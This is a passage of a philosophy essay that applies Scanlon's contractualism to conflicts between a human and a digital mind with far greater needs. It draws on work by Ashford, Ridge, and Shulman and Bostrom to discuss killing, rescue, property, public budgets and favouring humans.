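Now suppose a surgeon can save D only by removing the power cell from H's chest, which would kill her. H would lose the same 40 units as before, but she can now also object that she wants control over her own body and an assurance that nobody will cut her open whenever her parts would be more useful elsewhere. Scanlon suggests in his 1998 book, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that people might accept that "the positive value of saving others does not justify killing someone". This rule protects H, and D also has good reason to want it if other minds have even more to lose than D does.

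H's protection may be weaker if saving D doesn't require using her. Suppose boiling coolant is about to flood D's server, and a technician can divert it into a tunnel where H is working. H's death would be a side effect, because D would be just as safe if the tunnel were empty. Many people would steer a runaway tram away from five people and towards one, so perhaps preventing a large enough loss can justify this kind of killing. But they might well hesitate to steer it away from a young man and towards an old woman. This suggests that saving one individual's longer future justifies a killing less easily than saving a greater number of lives does.

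In the third case, H owns the generator that powers her life support, and D asks her for it. Scanlon's Rescue Principle, as stated in the encyclopedia entry, requires people to prevent something very bad if they can do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Dying is more than a moderate sacrifice, so H may refuse. But the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford has argued that similar reasoning supports a principle requiring great sacrifices, such as giving away most of one's income, if they are much smaller than the harm they prevent. H's death is a much smaller loss than D's when measured in units, so this principle would require H to give up the generator. To avoid that conclusion, H has to appeal to security again.

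Owning the generator gives H only limited protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that someone can own a thing and still have a duty to give it away. At most, her ownership means that others may not take the generator by force. Property rules also need a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. If humans owned every generator simply because they were there first, digital minds without electricity could reasonably reject those rules. H's best reason for refusing is that she will die without the generator. If she had a spare, she would have to let D use it.

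In the fourth case, a public budget can pay for either H's treatment or D's power supply. The money isn't H's, and an official who funds D doesn't kill her or use her body. H is therefore in much the same position as in the rescue, unless the government has already promised her treatment. Scanlon argues that a promise may be broken to meet a third party's serious need, but not whenever the third party would gain more, because nobody could then rely on a promise. A promise gives H some protection, although D's need is very serious. D could also ask why the government made the promise only to humans.

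H might argue that D's makers should pay, since they chose to build a mind with such large needs. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people who could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. They expect that society would regulate this, perhaps by requiring prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. A similar bond from D's makers would cover D's electricity so that the public didn't have to. But if the makers went bankrupt, they would be to blame and D would still need help, like a child whose parents had abandoned it.

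The official should also try to avoid having to make such choices. Scanlon considers a pond where unsupervised children keep falling in. Besides deciding whether to rescue each child, people could fence the pond or hire a lifeguard, and he thinks others could reject a principle that let people take no such precautions. If H's treatment and D's power regularly compete for the same money, H and D could each reject a principle that let officials make no attempt to provide for both.

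### Whether H's objection assumes what it should prove

H might simply say that she has a right to her own body. Scanlon thinks a contractualist can't use this as a ground for rejection, because the theory is supposed to explain what rights are and why they matter. If someone told White only that Grey had a right to keep his organ, White could reasonably ask why he should accept that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses a broader version of this objection. If people could reject principles for permitting wrong acts, they would have to know which acts were wrong before using the theory, and then they wouldn't need it. The entry replies that wrongness isn't something that happens to an individual, so nobody can cite it as a personal reason for rejecting a principle. But H can cite what a surgeon would do to her. Ridge (2001), in *Saving Scanlon*, also thinks the usual objection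 rests on a misunderstanding. He argues that Scanlon's grounds for rejection are reasons that individuals have on their own behalf. The objection might succeed if those grounds had to be agent-neutral, meaning reasons for everyone alike.

This allows H to object without mentioning her rights, but she still has to show that her reason outweighs D's. If security matters only because it improves her life, it can't be worth more to her than her whole life, which is at most 80 units, and D's million would outweigh that. So she has to argue that the strength of her reason isn't proportional to the wellbeing at stake. Scanlon agrees that it needn't be, but then it is hard to explain why her reason is strong enough without assuming that killing her would be wrong.

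Scanlon tries to answer part of this worry by asking whether someone who thought only about herself would give up secure possession of her organs in exchange for being able to demand other people's. If she wouldn't, we don't seem to need a moral judgement to explain why she may keep them. H wouldn't make this exchange with D, but D would if there were no larger minds that could make demands on it.

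Scanlon adds that when different people could reasonably make different choices, each has a reason to want to decide for herself. Requiring everyone to hand over vital parts would take that decision away from H. She can give this reason without mentioning rights, but Scanlon has no formula for weighing it against a million units. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) says he is still struggling with how much moral content such judgements about reasons already have.

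One might also object that we can be much surer that nobody may cut H open than that her reasons for wanting security are stronger than D's reasons for wanting the power cell. Scanlon accepts that Grey's case has a similar mismatch. He answers that if we treated Grey's entitlement as a basic moral fact, we would have nothing to say to White about why he should accept it. If we treated H's entitlement that way, we would likewise have nothing to say to D. Still, it seems reasonable to be more confident that H may refuse than that this theory can explain why.

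### D's use of the same grounds

D can appeal to all of these grounds too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a similar problem in the case of charity. An affluent woman may say that a principle demanding all her time and energy fails to respect her as a person, but a destitute woman may say the same about a principle that leaves her to starve. If H can object to a surgeon removing her power cell, D can object to an engineer dismantling its server to save H.

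| Choice | Is H protected against D? | Is D protected against H if their roles are reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| A rescuer can reach only one of them | No | Yes, if the larger loss decides |
| Someone must kill one to save the other | Yes, though less clearly if the death is a side effect | Yes |
| One owns life support that the other needs | Yes, as long as her life depends on it | Yes, as long as its existence depends on it |
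| A public budget can fund only one | Only if she has an earlier promise, or D's makers pay | Yes, if the larger loss decides |

These grounds protect D whenever they protect H, and D's larger loss still counts in its favour when they don't apply. Protecting D can also harm other humans. If nobody may kill one individual to save others, a thousand people may not dismantle D to save their own lives. They could argue for an exception when enough lives are at stake, but D could use the same exception against H if D's loss counted as much as the loss of many human lives.

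Shulman and Bostrom accept that many moral theories don't require people to give up their possessions to whoever would benefit most, and forbid others to redistribute them. But they think humans could lose a great deal without anyone violating that prohibition. If digital minds were cheap to make, competition might push wages down to the cost of running one, which could be too little for a human to live on. If a government responded with a basic income meant to benefit everyone equally, most of the money would go to digital minds, because the sum that kept a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. If digital minds had equal votes and vastly outnumbered humans, they could also change the tax system and the rules of property. H could be unable to afford fuel even if she kept her organs, her generator and her vote.

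### Favouring humans

Some people would reply that humans may simply put other humans first, and Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Bernard Williams for a view of this kind. They warn about the history of such arguments, but they also consider whether differences between minds could justify different treatment. Some digital minds may be so unlike humans that people would owe them different things, and treating them differently needn't be prejudice.

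But Shulman and Bostrom don't think this could justify discriminating against an emulation of a human brain, which would be very similar to a human. Nor would it justify giving less to a mind because of differences that make its needs weightier, and D's million years are such a difference.

A contractualist can allow some partiality without favouring humans as such. If a mother may save her own daughter first, other people may also put those they love first, and so may any digital mind that loves someone. A principle that let everyone put humans first would offer D nothing in return, and D could object to it as people object to the racial principle. D's objection is especially strong if D pays taxes and lives under the same laws as H, and the person favouring humans is a public official.

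Shulman and Bostrom defend a compromise that keeps some privileges for humans by comparing humans to other minorities that many people think it acceptable to protect despite the expense, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. For this reason, D might accept a tax to keep humans alive, but letting D die so that H could have the electricity would be much harder to justify.
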